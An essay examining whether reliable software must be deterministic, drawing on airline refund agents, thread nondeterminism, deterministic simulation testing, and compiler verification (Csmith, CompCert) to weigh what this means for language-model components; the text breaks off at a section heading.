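# Whether reliable software must be deterministic, and what follows for probabilistic AI components

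## The argument for determinism and the terms it uses

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the stated inputs are the same. Most conventional software is deterministic, or close enough that programmers treat it as such, and many engineers consider determinism necessary for reliability. They reason that nobody can depend on a program that may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do give different answers to the same question. Now that companies use these models to handle refunds and write code, these engineers have concluded that a language model belongs in a reliable system only where deterministic code surrounds it and makes the final decision.

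An airline's refund policy illustrates the argument for determinism. Suppose the airline refunds any ticket that a customer cancels at least 24 hours before departure. A programmer can write that policy as a rule that subtracts the cancellation time from the departure time and issues a refund if the result is 24 hours or more. Every customer who cancels 30 hours ahead gets a refund. If the programmer makes a mistake, such as comparing times from two different time zones, the rule goes wrong in the same way every time. A tester who finds one bad case can therefore reproduce it, correct the line and confirm that the correction worked.

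Now suppose the airline replaces the rule with a language model that reads the customer's message and the written policy, then decides. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine such a system receiving the same refund request five times under identical conditions. It approves the refund three times and denies it twice. Some of these decisions are wrong whichever answer the policy calls for, and two customers in the same position may be treated differently, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly lawsuits. A tester who sees one correct answer in a trial run also learns little about what the next customer will get, and rerunning a request after a complaint may produce the right answer without revealing the fault.

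The worry is about predictability as well as the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues compare two systems that both succeed on 60 percent of their tasks. One succeeds on the same tasks every time, so staff can learn which requests not to give it. The other has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so staff cannot learn which requests will fail. In regulated industries, a company may also have to show auditors that it followed a particular procedure for a particular transaction. Salesforce, a large business-software firm, warns its customers that "the agent decided" will not satisfy a compliance review.

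### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for determinism runs as follows.

1. Software is reliable only if one can know in advance what it will do.
2. One can know this only if it gives the same output for the same input.
3. Probabilistic AI components do not give the same output for the same input.
4. So they cannot be reliable by themselves.
5. So they belong in a reliable system only inside deterministic code that has the last word.

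Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, states the first two steps almost in these words. He writes that a business cannot build on software, and programmers cannot maintain or debug it, if they do not know exactly what it does or if it might do something different the next time. The demand is stricter in aviation. AFuzion's *UAM Testing*, a page by a consultancy that advises aircraft makers on software, treats proof that the same inputs always give the same outputs as fundamental to any system on which lives depend. Determinism is appealing partly because it makes test results more informative. A test of a deterministic program shows what it will do with that input as long as the program and the stated conditions stay the same. If a component's output varies, a test samples only one of the possible results.

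The rest of the argument appears most openly in writing about building with language models. In *Grounded Inference*, O'Neill (2026) contrasts a line of code, which is a command, with a prompt (the text a user or programmer supplies to a model), which only makes some outputs more likely than others. Careful wording can therefore raise the odds of a valid result but cannot guarantee one. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* draws on the firm's early deployments and concludes that language models alone "aren't reliable engines for agents".

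O'Neill proposes enclosing the model in conventional code that passes it only the fragments of data that need interpretation, checks its output against a fixed format or rule, and blocks anything that fails. In the airline's case, the model might extract the booking number and time of cancellation from a rambling email, but ordinary code would still apply the 24-hour rule to determine whether to pay.

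*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that decisions such as how much capital a bank should allocate require an answer that stays the same from day to day and that an outsider can reconstruct from the same inputs. It grants that checks and human review around a model have some value, but argues that if a model needs so many safeguards before anyone can use it safely, the builders chose the wrong technology for the job.

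The fourth step follows from the first three. The fifth needs a further assumption, because giving fixed code the final decision is useful only if the code can tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, or at least limit the damage a bad one does. It is easy to write a rule that checks whether a refund stays under $500, but much less easy to write one that checks whether a model has understood an angry customer.

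Much of the argument also depends on what "know" means. An engineer who wants to know what the software will do with a particular request will struggle without repeatable output. But an engineer who only needs to know how often it mishandles requests, such as one in 100,000, can learn that about a component whose output varies.

### Specifications and compilers

Engineers do not always use "deterministic" in the sense given above. A glossary in The Air Current, an aviation publication, notes that people sometimes apply the word to conventional, logic-based software as opposed to machine learning, although a "frozen" model, one that has stopped learning, may also be deterministic on suitable hardware. Whether software is deterministic also depends on what counts as an input. A function that returns the current time gives a new answer at every call, but it is deterministic if the clock reading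 counts as an input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the same point about servers that run language models, which process many people's requests together. The server may be deterministic as a function of the whole batch, while a single user, who cannot see the other requests, gets varying answers.

A probabilistic component is any part of a system whose output can differ when the stated inputs are the same. A language model is one, and so is a clerk who decides refunds by hand.

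People can call an output wrong only by judging it against a specification, a statement of what the system must do. The airline's 24-hour policy is a small one. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates the specification, which describes the machine, from the requirement, which describes what people need from it. Her example, from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was that the computer leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers who wrote it meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of a valve that let in catalyst, the substance that drives the reaction. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve. The valve stayed open, as the programmers intended, and the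 reactor overheated.

Programming languages have specifications too, and compilers have to meet them. A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into the machine code that a processor runs. The language's specification defines what each construction in the source must do, and it can be long. Java's runs to 892 pages, according to the essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. If the translated program does something the specification forbids, the compiler has a bug that somebody can fix. Compilers matter to the argument because a language model that turns English instructions into working code resembles a compiler, and programmers disagree about whether determinism is what separates the two.

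### Language models, temperature and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training fixes the numbers inside the network, so in principle the same input text always yields the same probabilities for the next token, and the variation enters when the surrounding software picks a token using those probabilities. If the text so far is "Your refund is", for example, the model might give "approved" a probability of 0.6 and "denied" a probability of 0.4. The software draws one at random with those odds, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token, so an early draw can change everything that follows.

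Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.5, the software squares both numbers, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, or about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At 2, the probabilities move closer together, to about 0.55 and 0.45. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every customer whose request produced these probabilities would read "approved", whether or not the policy entitled them to a refund. This makes the model deterministic in theory, but, as O'Neill points out, small rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware can still change the output.

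An agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. A refund agent might look up the booking, search the fare rules and then send an instruction to the payment system. The software adds the result of each action to the model's input, and the model then produces the next action. Salesforce reports that in an earlier version of its agent product, even a simple conversation took at least three passes through the model: one to choose which specialised part of the agent should handle the request, one to choose an action and one to write the reply. Longer tasks took five or more passes, and two runs of the same request can diverge at any pass.

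### Failure probability and independence

The failure probability of a component is the chance that it gives a wrong output on one use. If the customer in the five-run example was entitled to the refund, the model failed twice in five tries. This suggests a failure probability of roughly 40 percent for that request, though five tries are too few for a reliable estimate. Much smaller probabilities matter when a system handles many requests. In the headline of PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), a payments executive warns that a 1 percent error rate can mean 100 problems a day, as one would expect at 10,000 uses a day.

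Suppose the airline now has two components judge every request, and a wrong decision takes effect only when both are wrong. Each has a 1 percent probability of failing on a request. Their failures are statistically independent if learning that one has failed on a request doesn't change the probability that the other has failed on it. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is the product 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one request in 10,000. At 10,000 requests a day, the airline would expect one wrong decision a day instead of 100.

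The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The same badly worded email may cause both components to fail. If the second fails on half of the requests where the first fails, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or once in 200 uses, even though each component's own failure rate is unchanged. The airline can then expect 50 wrong decisions a day.

### Who holds the view and who disputes it

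*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that people who compare language models to compilers overlook the difference in determinism. For safety-critical systems, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's requirement that flight-critical software execute deterministically. Business-software firms base their case for determinism on their customers' procedures. Salesforce, which has moved such procedures into fixed rules, holds that a loan approval cannot depend on an agent that reasons through the steps differently each time.

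Several programming writers reject the second step, that knowing what software will do requires the same output for the same input. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* attributes the trouble with language models to prompts, which, unlike programming languages, have no specification defining what the result must do. *llm assisted coding is not deterministic does it matter* (2026) gives the counterexample of a casino, which can predict its takings over many spins even though no one can predict a single spin. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* argues that engineers have always built dependable systems out of undependable parts and can do so again with tests and feedback.

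People who take a reliability engineering approach ask how often a component fails and how much failure is acceptable for its use. Shaw wants developers to decide, for each project, how much confidence they need in each important property, but she also holds that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering demands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assumes that the results of agents in finance will vary between runs and prescribes repeated tests, for which testers set minimum acceptable results in advance.

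## What determinism guarantees and what it does not

The second step of the argument is that one can know in advance what software will do only if it gives the same output for the same input. Whether a program does so depends on what counts as its input and which of its effects count as its output, and people often leave these choices unstated. Edward Lee's *Determinism* (2021) makes both choices part of its definition of determinism. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for more determinism in software since at least 2006.

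### Inputs, observations and models

Let I(*r*) be the chosen inputs of a run *r*, and O(*r*) what an observer records about that run. The program is deterministic, relative to the choice of I and O, if any two runs *r* and *s* with I(*r*) = I(*s*) also have O(*r*) = O(*s*). Counting more things as inputs can make a nondeterministic program deterministic but never the reverse, because fewer pairs of runs then have equal inputs. Recording more about each run has the opposite effect, because two runs can then differ in more ways.

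One example is a raffle program that takes the number of tickets sold and prints a winning ticket. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to turn a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The program takes its seed from the clock when it starts.

| Stated inputs | Recorded about each run | Deterministic? |
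|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | Winning ticket | No |
| Number of tickets and clock reading | Winning ticket | Yes |
| Number of tickets and clock reading | Winning ticket and running time | No |

The program and the computer are the same in every row. The last row reflects Alex Pshenichkin's point about processors in *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* that even a simple operation with a fixed result stops being deterministic once the observer also measures how long it takes, because caches and other optimisations make its speed vary. Timing differences can then change results, for example when two transactions race to change the same record. Whether a language-model server counts as deterministic can also depend on whether other users' requests are treated as inputs.

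Inputs are easy to overlook. *at tigerbeetle*, a programmer's account of working on the financial database TigerBeetle, describes a test that, with one particular seed, crashed every time in the release version of the program and never in the debugging version. The test was deterministic only if the version was counted as an input along with the seed.

Lee also holds that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. In an earlier article, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), Lee calls a model deterministic if it has "exactly one behavior, given the inputs to the model". A C program, for example, is a model that describes how a chip should behave. The chip may behave differently if it overheats or a stray particle flips a bit in its memory. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) instead treats determinism as an attribute of the system under study.

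Lee's usage usefully splits the claim "this machine is deterministic" into two claims that need different support. An engineer can establish that a program allows only one behaviour by reasoning about the program, but has to observe the hardware to establish that it follows the program. Digital chips have a very good record of doing so. Lee notes that they routinely perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without a mistake.

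### Correctness, predictability, stability and specification

Determinism does not make a program correct. A function that should add two numbers but always returns 7 is deterministic, and a test that checks only 3 + 4 will pass every time.

A nondeterministic program can be correct, because correctness requires only that every output the program can produce for an input satisfies the specification. For example, a route planner might run two searches in parallel and return whichever route it finds first, so a traveller who asks for the way from the station to the airport may get a different answer each morning. The planner has no bug if the specification allows any route that connects the two places and uses only open roads, and both searches return only such routes. Lee points out that nondeterminism makes testing harder, because a tester can no longer compare the output with a single right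 answer. The tester of the route planner needs a program that can check any route against the specification.

Determinism does not guarantee predictability. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, which is why the developers in TigerBeetle's *August in TigerLand* (2025) can check a published release against a fresh build by comparing hashes. But nobody knows how to tell what a new file's hash will be without computing it. Someone who wants a file whose hash starts with 20 zeros has to try about a million files (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that even the philosopher Karl Popper confused determinism with predictability, because he defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that future states "can be predicted". Conversely,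 the casino in the previous section has predictable takings even though individual spins are unpredictable.

A tiny change in input can also greatly change how a deterministic system behaves. Lee's example is three billiard balls on a line, with the middle one at rest and the other two rolling towards it from opposite sides. Suppose the left and middle balls have a mass of 1 and the right ball a mass of 2, both outer balls move at one metre per second, and the collisions lose no energy. If the left ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up at rest. If the right ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up rolling left at about 0.78 metres per second, however short the gap between the two arrivals. At an exact tie, both outcomes satisfy Newton's laws, and Lee takes the model to be nondeterministic at that point.

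Software has thresholds like this too. Under the airline's refund rule, a customer who cancels exactly 24 hours before departure gets the money back, and one who cancels a second later does not. The airline chose that cutoff, but a program that reads free text can change its decision at points nobody chose. A deterministic language model might always approve a request that ends in "thanks" and always deny the same request without it. Customers rarely send the same email word for word, so a guarantee that identical inputs produce identical outputs covers very few of the emails the airline will receive.

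Finally, a program can be deterministic without having a specification to judge it by. Suppose a program scores photographs for beauty and always gives a certain picture 62. If nobody has specified what the score should be, 62 is neither right nor wrong. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025) argue that people who praise conventional software because it "will always do that thing" are praising two qualities, repeatability and conformity to requirements. They add that for most real-world inputs to an AI system, nobody can define the expected output in advance. That is plausible for their example, a user who asks how to fix a broken lamp, but too sweeping as a claim about every use. For example, the airline's policy determines whether a particular customer should get a refund, regardless of whether a clerk, a rule or a language model makes the decision.

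### What programmers lose with threads

Programmers who have had to repair nondeterministic software have good reason to dislike it, and many of their worst experiences involve threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions, and a program with several threads runs several sequences at once on the same memory. If a program has only one thread, its starting state and inputs determine the whole run, because each instruction turns the current state of the memory into exactly one next state. When there are two threads, either can run the next instruction at any step, so the order can vary between runs. Two threads of 10 instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 50 in about 10²⁹.

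*Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software standard for cars, gives a very short program that can print four different results. Suppose a number on a server starts at 0, and the program asks the server to set it to 1, add 2 and report the result. The programmer expects 3, but the server handles each request in a separate thread, in no fixed order, so the program can also print 0, 1 or 2.

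Under these conditions, a passed test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. *The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) describes Ptolemy II, a modelling program that Lee's group began writing in 2000. Reviewers, including concurrency experts, examined the critical code, and the group's nightly tests on a two-processor machine covered 100 percent of it. Nobody noticed a problem until April 26, 2004, when the program deadlocked, with threads waiting for one another and none able to continue. If the code had been deterministic and unchanged, a test that passed in 2000 would also have passed in 2004.

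Nondeterminism can also mislead an engineer who only wants to know a failure rate. Menard and colleagues examined a brake assistant that the car-software consortium AUTOSAR supplies only as a demonstration. Video frames arrive about every 50 milliseconds and pass through a chain of components that find the lane, detect vehicles and decide whether to brake. Each component wakes every 50 milliseconds and reads a buffer that holds one item. If a new item arrives before the component has read the old one, the old one is lost. In 20 runs of 100,000 frames each, the assistant lost frames or matched them with the wrong lane data at an average rate of 5.60 percent, but the rate ranged from 0.018 percent in the best run to 22.25 percent in the worst. It seemed to depend heavily on how the components' wake-up times lined up. A tester who had seen only the best run would have underestimated the average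 by a factor of about 300.

The researchers then rebuilt the assistant from reactors, components that exchange timestamped messages and process them in timestamp order. The new version ran correctly and deterministically, but with extra delay, because each component had to allow for the slowest computation and the slowest message. The allowances for computation alone came to 60 milliseconds. A designer could shorten these allowances and accept occasional errors, but the program would report each error, whereas the original had silently dropped frames.

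Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, present reactors as a general way to run parts of a program in parallel without losing determinism. *Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (2025) describes a use in factory automation for Lingua Franca, a programming language built on reactors. Determinism need not slow a program down overall, since *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (2023) reports better performance in most cases.

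Another loss is composition, the ability to join working parts and get a working whole. Lee takes a standard piece of Java code in which an object stores a value and notifies a list of listeners whenever the value changes. The code works correctly with one thread but can fail with two. Suppose the value is a price and the listener is a screen. One thread sets the price to 10, and another then sets it to 20. The object now holds 20, but the notifications may reach the screen in the opposite order and leave it showing 10. Lee recommends joining deterministic parts in a deterministic way and adding nondeterminism only where the task calls for it, such as when several users compete for the same resource.

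Deterministic parts can combine into a nondeterministic whole if their stated inputs omit something that matters, such as timing. An engineer can describe a motor with deterministic equations and control it with a deterministic C program, but the motor's movement also depends on when each command arrives, which C has no way to express. A faster processor would run the same program correctly but move the motor differently. Lee reports that a new processor would therefore mean repeating an expensive certification, so aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus stockpile enough processors for an aircraft's entire production run, perhaps 50 years.

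### Replay, comparison and blame

Database developers have made the most use of determinism. A distributed database keeps its data on several machines, and its worst bugs may appear only when one machine crashes just as two messages arrive in an unusual order. A test on real machines might trigger such a bug once and never again. According to Antithesis' *is something bugging you*, the FoundationDB team wrote a simulator before writing any of the database. The simulator runs a whole cluster of machines inside a single-threaded process, and one random number generator drives everything that happens there.

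This method, deterministic simulation testing, starts from a seed, a number that determines which simulated machines crash, which messages arrive late and which disks fail. The real database code runs under these conditions while automatic checks look for violations. When a check fails, the developer reruns the simulator with the same seed, and the same events happen in the same order. The developer can add logging to the new run or pause it just before the failure. *Correct and robust, choose both* gives the example of seed 1094093328, which a programmer can type into a single command to reproduce a failed run on a laptop. Pshenichkin, whose company Antithesis sells this kind of testing, values the fact that engineers can alter the program's memory to see what changes, because they can always replay the original failure.

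The seed is enough to reproduce a run only if everything else stays the same, including the code. According to TigerBeetle's documentation, replay therefore needs both the seed and the identifier of the exact code version. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB, says replay also gives confidence in repairs. That confidence is limited because the repaired program may use the random numbers in a different order and never encounter the original combination of failures.

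FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes running tens of thousands of simulations a night. The team's favourite test was to cut the network connections of randomly chosen machines one by one and restore them in random order. Antithesis reports that customers filed only one or two bug reports in FoundationDB's history. Its founders came from FoundationDB and now sell the method, so they are hardly neutral, but the ability to replay rare failures at will is still a real advantage.

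Determinism also makes it possible to detect errors by comparing copies of data. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) explains that every copy of the database must end up identical, byte for byte. The simulator compares checksums, short numbers computed from the data, and any mismatch reveals an error even if nobody knows what the correct data is. If outputs could legitimately vary, a mismatch would not prove that anything was wrong. Copies that should be identical can also repair one another. If each has lost six of nine blocks of data but every block survives somewhere, each copy can fetch its missing blocks from the others. Caching also depends on determinism. An airline that calculates a fare by a fixed rule can store the result and reuse it, whereas a stored answer from a language model is just one of the answers the model could have produced, and it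 may be a bad one.

Determinism also helps engineers assign blame for a failure. Lee gives a short C function that reduces any number above 1,000 to 1,000, adds 1,000 if the number is positive, and sounds an alarm if the sum is negative. No correct run can reach the alarm. If it sounds anyway, engineers can rule out the function and look for a hardware fault or for other code that has overwritten its memory. By contrast, the software that Toyota's critics examined after reports of cars accelerating by themselves had threads that shared unprotected variables, and Lee notes that it had too many correct behaviours for anyone to test. Investigators found no conclusive evidence that the software had caused any of the incidents.

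Replay helps only with failures that a test has triggered. In 2024 TigerBeetle hired Kyle Kingsbury, whose Jepsen tests check from the outside whether a database's answers obey stated rules. These tests do not require runs to be repeatable. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes a query Kingsbury found that returned nothing when it should have returned a payment. Two of TigerBeetle's own randomised tests, including its simulator, ran queries of this kind but missed the bug because the records they generated were too regular to trigger it. Once the developers made the test data less regular, they could reproduce the failure at will, and they fixed it. The company had already begun work on a second test to use alongside the simulator, described in TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024), which runs the database on real networks and disks.

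### The second step reconsidered

For an engineer who needs to know the exact output for a particular request, the second step is close to true by definition, but determinism is not enough. Someone must also have run the program on that input or worked through its logic. Working through the logic is easy for Lee's alarm function but impractical for a hash function.

Most users instead need to know that the output will be acceptable, and here the second step is false. An engineer can establish that every route the planner might return is valid without knowing which one it will return. An engineer can also learn how often a varying component fails, but the brake assistant shows that a single run can reveal almost nothing about that rate when an uncontrolled condition, such as the components' starting times, differs from run to run. Deterministic software needs similar care in choosing what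 to test, as TigerBeetle's overly regular records showed.

Replay is the best argument for determinism, but it requires determinism only during testing, not in production. FoundationDB and TigerBeetle run in production on real networks, where messages arrive in an unpredictable order. Their developers gained confidence in them by making that order an input they could control in tests. Variation in production can even be useful, since retrying an operation under exactly the same conditions would only repeat a deterministic failure. Engineers have reason to avoid variation that they can neither record nor reproduce, because it makes faults far harder to find and failure rates harder to trust. That is a good reason to log a probabilistic component's seeds, versions and inputs, but it does not require the component to give the same answer every time it receives the same request.

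## Compilers: repeatable output and preserved meaning

Few C programmers read the machine code their compiler produces. Some people who build software with language models expect source code to go unread too, as programmers write instructions in English and a model turns them into a program. Trail of Bits reports hearing this repeatedly at an industry summit in New York in late 2025. People there compared today's sceptics to the programmers who resisted C about forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly language, in which a programmer writes each processor instruction.

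The programmer Vivek Haldar argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that natural language is another large step up in abstraction, as C was from assembly. He does not claim that language models share every property of compilers.

The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic. Loukides argues that at almost every stage in the history of programming, programmers have had some text from which they could work out exactly what the computer would do. Borrowing a phrase from the programmer Kevlin Henney, Loukides calls this text a "repository of determinism". Early compilers were so unreliable that programmers often had to read the assembly code to find out why a program had failed. As compilers improved, the source code became the repository instead. Loukides doubts that a prompt can be the next one, even at temperature zero, because programmers keep rewording their prompts and suppliers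 keep updating their models. Either change can produce a completely different program, which someone then has to understand and debug from scratch.

This is a good objection to throwing the source code away and regenerating it from the prompt. It is much weaker if a team asks a model for code once, then keeps, reads and tests the result, because the saved code no longer varies. The blogger vrypan points out that a customer who asks a human developer for a program that sorts 1,000 numbers cannot predict the code either, and cares only whether the program always sorts them correctly.

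### The increment function and the Vendetect repair

Trail of Bits bases its case on semantic preservation, which means that a compiler must produce machine code that behaves as the source program should under the rules of its language. The compiler may arrange a loop in different ways or use different registers (small, fast storage slots in the processor), but it may not change what the program does. Language models have no such requirement. Asked to "add error handling to this function", a model might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it might do something different next time.

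A request to translate existing code leaves less room for interpretation, so Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that takes a whole number *n* and returns *n* + 1. All three produced the obvious Python version, which also returns *n* + 1. But C stores such numbers in a fixed space, typically 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that number gives 2,147,483,648 in Python, but in C the result is undefined, so the language standard permits anything, including a crash or wrapping around to −2,147,483,648. None of the models mentioned the difference, and Trail of Bits argues that no model could translate the function exactly without knowing what its programmer expected to happen at the limit.

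The difference could matter if other code relied on the wraparound. But it is a strange example of harm from nondeterminism, since three separate models gave the same answer. That answer may not even have been wrong, because the Python function gives the correct result for every input where C defines one. The models lacked information about the programmer's intentions, which neither the C code nor the prompt contained.

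The other example is real. A developer ran Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that searches two code repositories for copied passages, and it crashed. The developer asked Anthropic's model Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it as a loop. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, but Vendetect's inputs never led to more than a few nested calls. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool's output was empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a repository with two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. A Mac's file system treats such names as identical by default, so Git, the program that manages the repository, had stopped with an error, which Vendetect had correctly reported.

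Trail of Bits concludes that programmers should always review and test a model's output, treating it like code from a junior developer who has never seen the project. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the model being random, because a deterministic model that made the same diagnosis would have broken Vendetect every time.

### Random compilers and repeatable models

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* agrees that language models are not compilers but denies that nondeterminism is the reason. It gives the example of a compiler that picks a register at random whenever more than one would work. Two compilations of the same source code would almost never produce the same machine code, but both programs would do what the source code requires, so the compiler would be as useful as a deterministic one.

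The essay then makes a language model's output repeatable, using a short script that prompts a small model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. With the temperature at zero, the model gave the same story on both runs shown. It also did so at a higher temperature when the script fixed the random seed. At the higher temperature without a fixed seed, the story changed. The essay argues that a programmer who switched to the repeatable settings would still run into all the usual problems with the model's code. It attributes these problems to prompts, because they lack the semantics, or defined meaning, of programming languages.

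That is slightly too strong, because a request in English can determine which outputs are right. One example is a request for a program that sorts 1,000 numbers in ascending order. "Fix the authentication bug", one of Trail of Bits's examples, doesn't specify the bug or the security properties the repair must preserve. Prompts vary in how much they specify, and changing the temperature doesn't affect this.

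The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point in the late 1970s, without mentioning randomness, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He rejected the idea that computers would be easier to use if people could instruct them in natural language. He argued that the few simple rules of formal notation exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. As evidence, he cited the history of mathematics, where symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. Natural language would also add to the total work, because the person and the machine would both have to do more to understand each other. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed this way would be as hard to build as to use.

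Engineers have since built machines that take instructions in ordinary language, and millions of people use them. Dijkstra's warning about ambiguity still applies, whether the model is deterministic or random. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, thinks Dijkstra would have been wrong to reject describing a program and letting a model write it. In reply to the complaint that models aren't deterministic, Haldar points to variation that programmers already tolerate. Caches behave unpredictably, and just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs, decide what to translate based on how people are using it. Haldar thinks tests are especially practical in programming, because anyone can run the generated code and compare the result with what they wanted.

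Caches and just-in-time compilers may change a program's speed but must not change its answers, which supports the view that variation is harmless within limits set by a specification. Haldar's tests also require a specification.

### Random tests of real compilers

Ordinary compilers do not always preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports errors found during a three-year search. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each end by printing a checksum of their variables' final values. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually showed which.

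The comparison works only if each test program has a single correct result. The version of the C standard the researchers used lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as exceeding the largest allowed whole number, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs whose results depend on these behaviours. The researchers did not require the compilers to produce the same machine code, and different compilers rarely do. A programmer who picked one of these compilers at random for each build would have something much like the imaginary random compiler, and Csmith could still test it.

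Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. In code compiled by one version of GCC, a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 returned true. The compiler mishandled the comparison between a signed and an unsigned number, even with its optimisations turned off. A version of LLVM simplified the test "*x* equals 0 or *x* is less than −3" to "*x* is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when *x* is 0.

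In a separate experiment with a million random programs, the rate of wrong code ranged from 0.0054 to 0.0426 percent across 11 versions of GCC and from 0.0002 to 7.5 percent across 10 versions of LLVM. The results show that a compiler can be repeatable and still mistranslate valid programs, but the test programs were designed to strain compilers, so the rates don't show how often compilers mistranslate ordinary code. Repeatability was still useful because developers who received a small program that triggered a failure could reproduce it, and they fixed most of the bugs.

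### The CompCert proof

Csmith had much less success with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, begins by defining semantic preservation. Let *S* be the source program and *C* the compiled program. An observable behaviour is everything the outside world can see a program do, such as its inputs and outputs and whether it finishes. *S* is safe if it can never do anything undefined. The compiler preserves the semantics of *S* if:

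*S* is safe ⇒ every observable behaviour of *C* is a possible behaviour of *S*

The definition allows *C* to have only some of the behaviours of *S*. Suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints A and the other B. The language lets either function run first, so the program may print AB or BA. A compiler may produce code that always prints AB, or code that always prints BA, but not code that prints AA. A compiler that chose randomly between the two permitted orders each time it ran would also satisfy the definition.

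Leroy's version of CompCert translates a program in 14 small passes, using eight intermediate languages. For each pass, the developers proved that every step of the original program corresponds to steps of the translated program with the same visible effects. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole sequence does too. The developers wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76 percent were the correctness proof. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, the code CompCert produced ran on average 12 percent slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting.

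The determinism of the languages, rather than of the compiler, made this proof easier. Leroy gave C a fixed order of evaluation, so each program had only one behaviour for given inputs. He could then follow that behaviour step by step and show that the compiled program did the same.

Part of CompCert may not be repeatable. The compiler assigns values to registers with an unproved algorithm, then uses a proved checker to make sure that no two values needed at the same time share a register. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) say in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that running this algorithm several times on the same function might give different assignments. Any assignment that passed the check would be acceptable, much as in the imaginary random compiler.

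Coq treats every function as a mathematical function, so it can prove that calling one twice with the same input gives equal results. Monniaux and Boulmé also warn that if outside code breaks this rule, the compiler could in theory reach a state that its proof excludes. They think this is unlikely in CompCert but not obviously impossible. Developers of a variant, CompCert-KVX, dealt with the problem in some places by declaring the outside code in Coq as a function that may return different values for the same input, so the proof no longer assumed repeatability.

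Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not cover. In one, the compiled code treated −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. They also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The compiler therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large, though the next tool in the chain rejected them. CompCert's main developer extended the proof, partly in response to these reports. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong code and none of the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler.

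According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. The unproved parts include some of the early processing of the source text and the final assembling and linking of the program. Users also have to trust Coq, the formal definitions of C and the processor, and the tools that turn the proved compiler into a running program. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a case in which CompCert gave a list three bytes instead of four because it misapplied C's rule for deciding which of two variables with the same name a line refers to.

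The theorem also does not cover running time or memory use. Running time matters in cryptography, where an attacker who can measure how long a calculation takes may be able to work out a secret key or password. A compiler can preserve every output and still introduce a timing difference that reveals the secret. Trail of Bits has added features to LLVM that let programmers require constant running time.

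### Checking each translation

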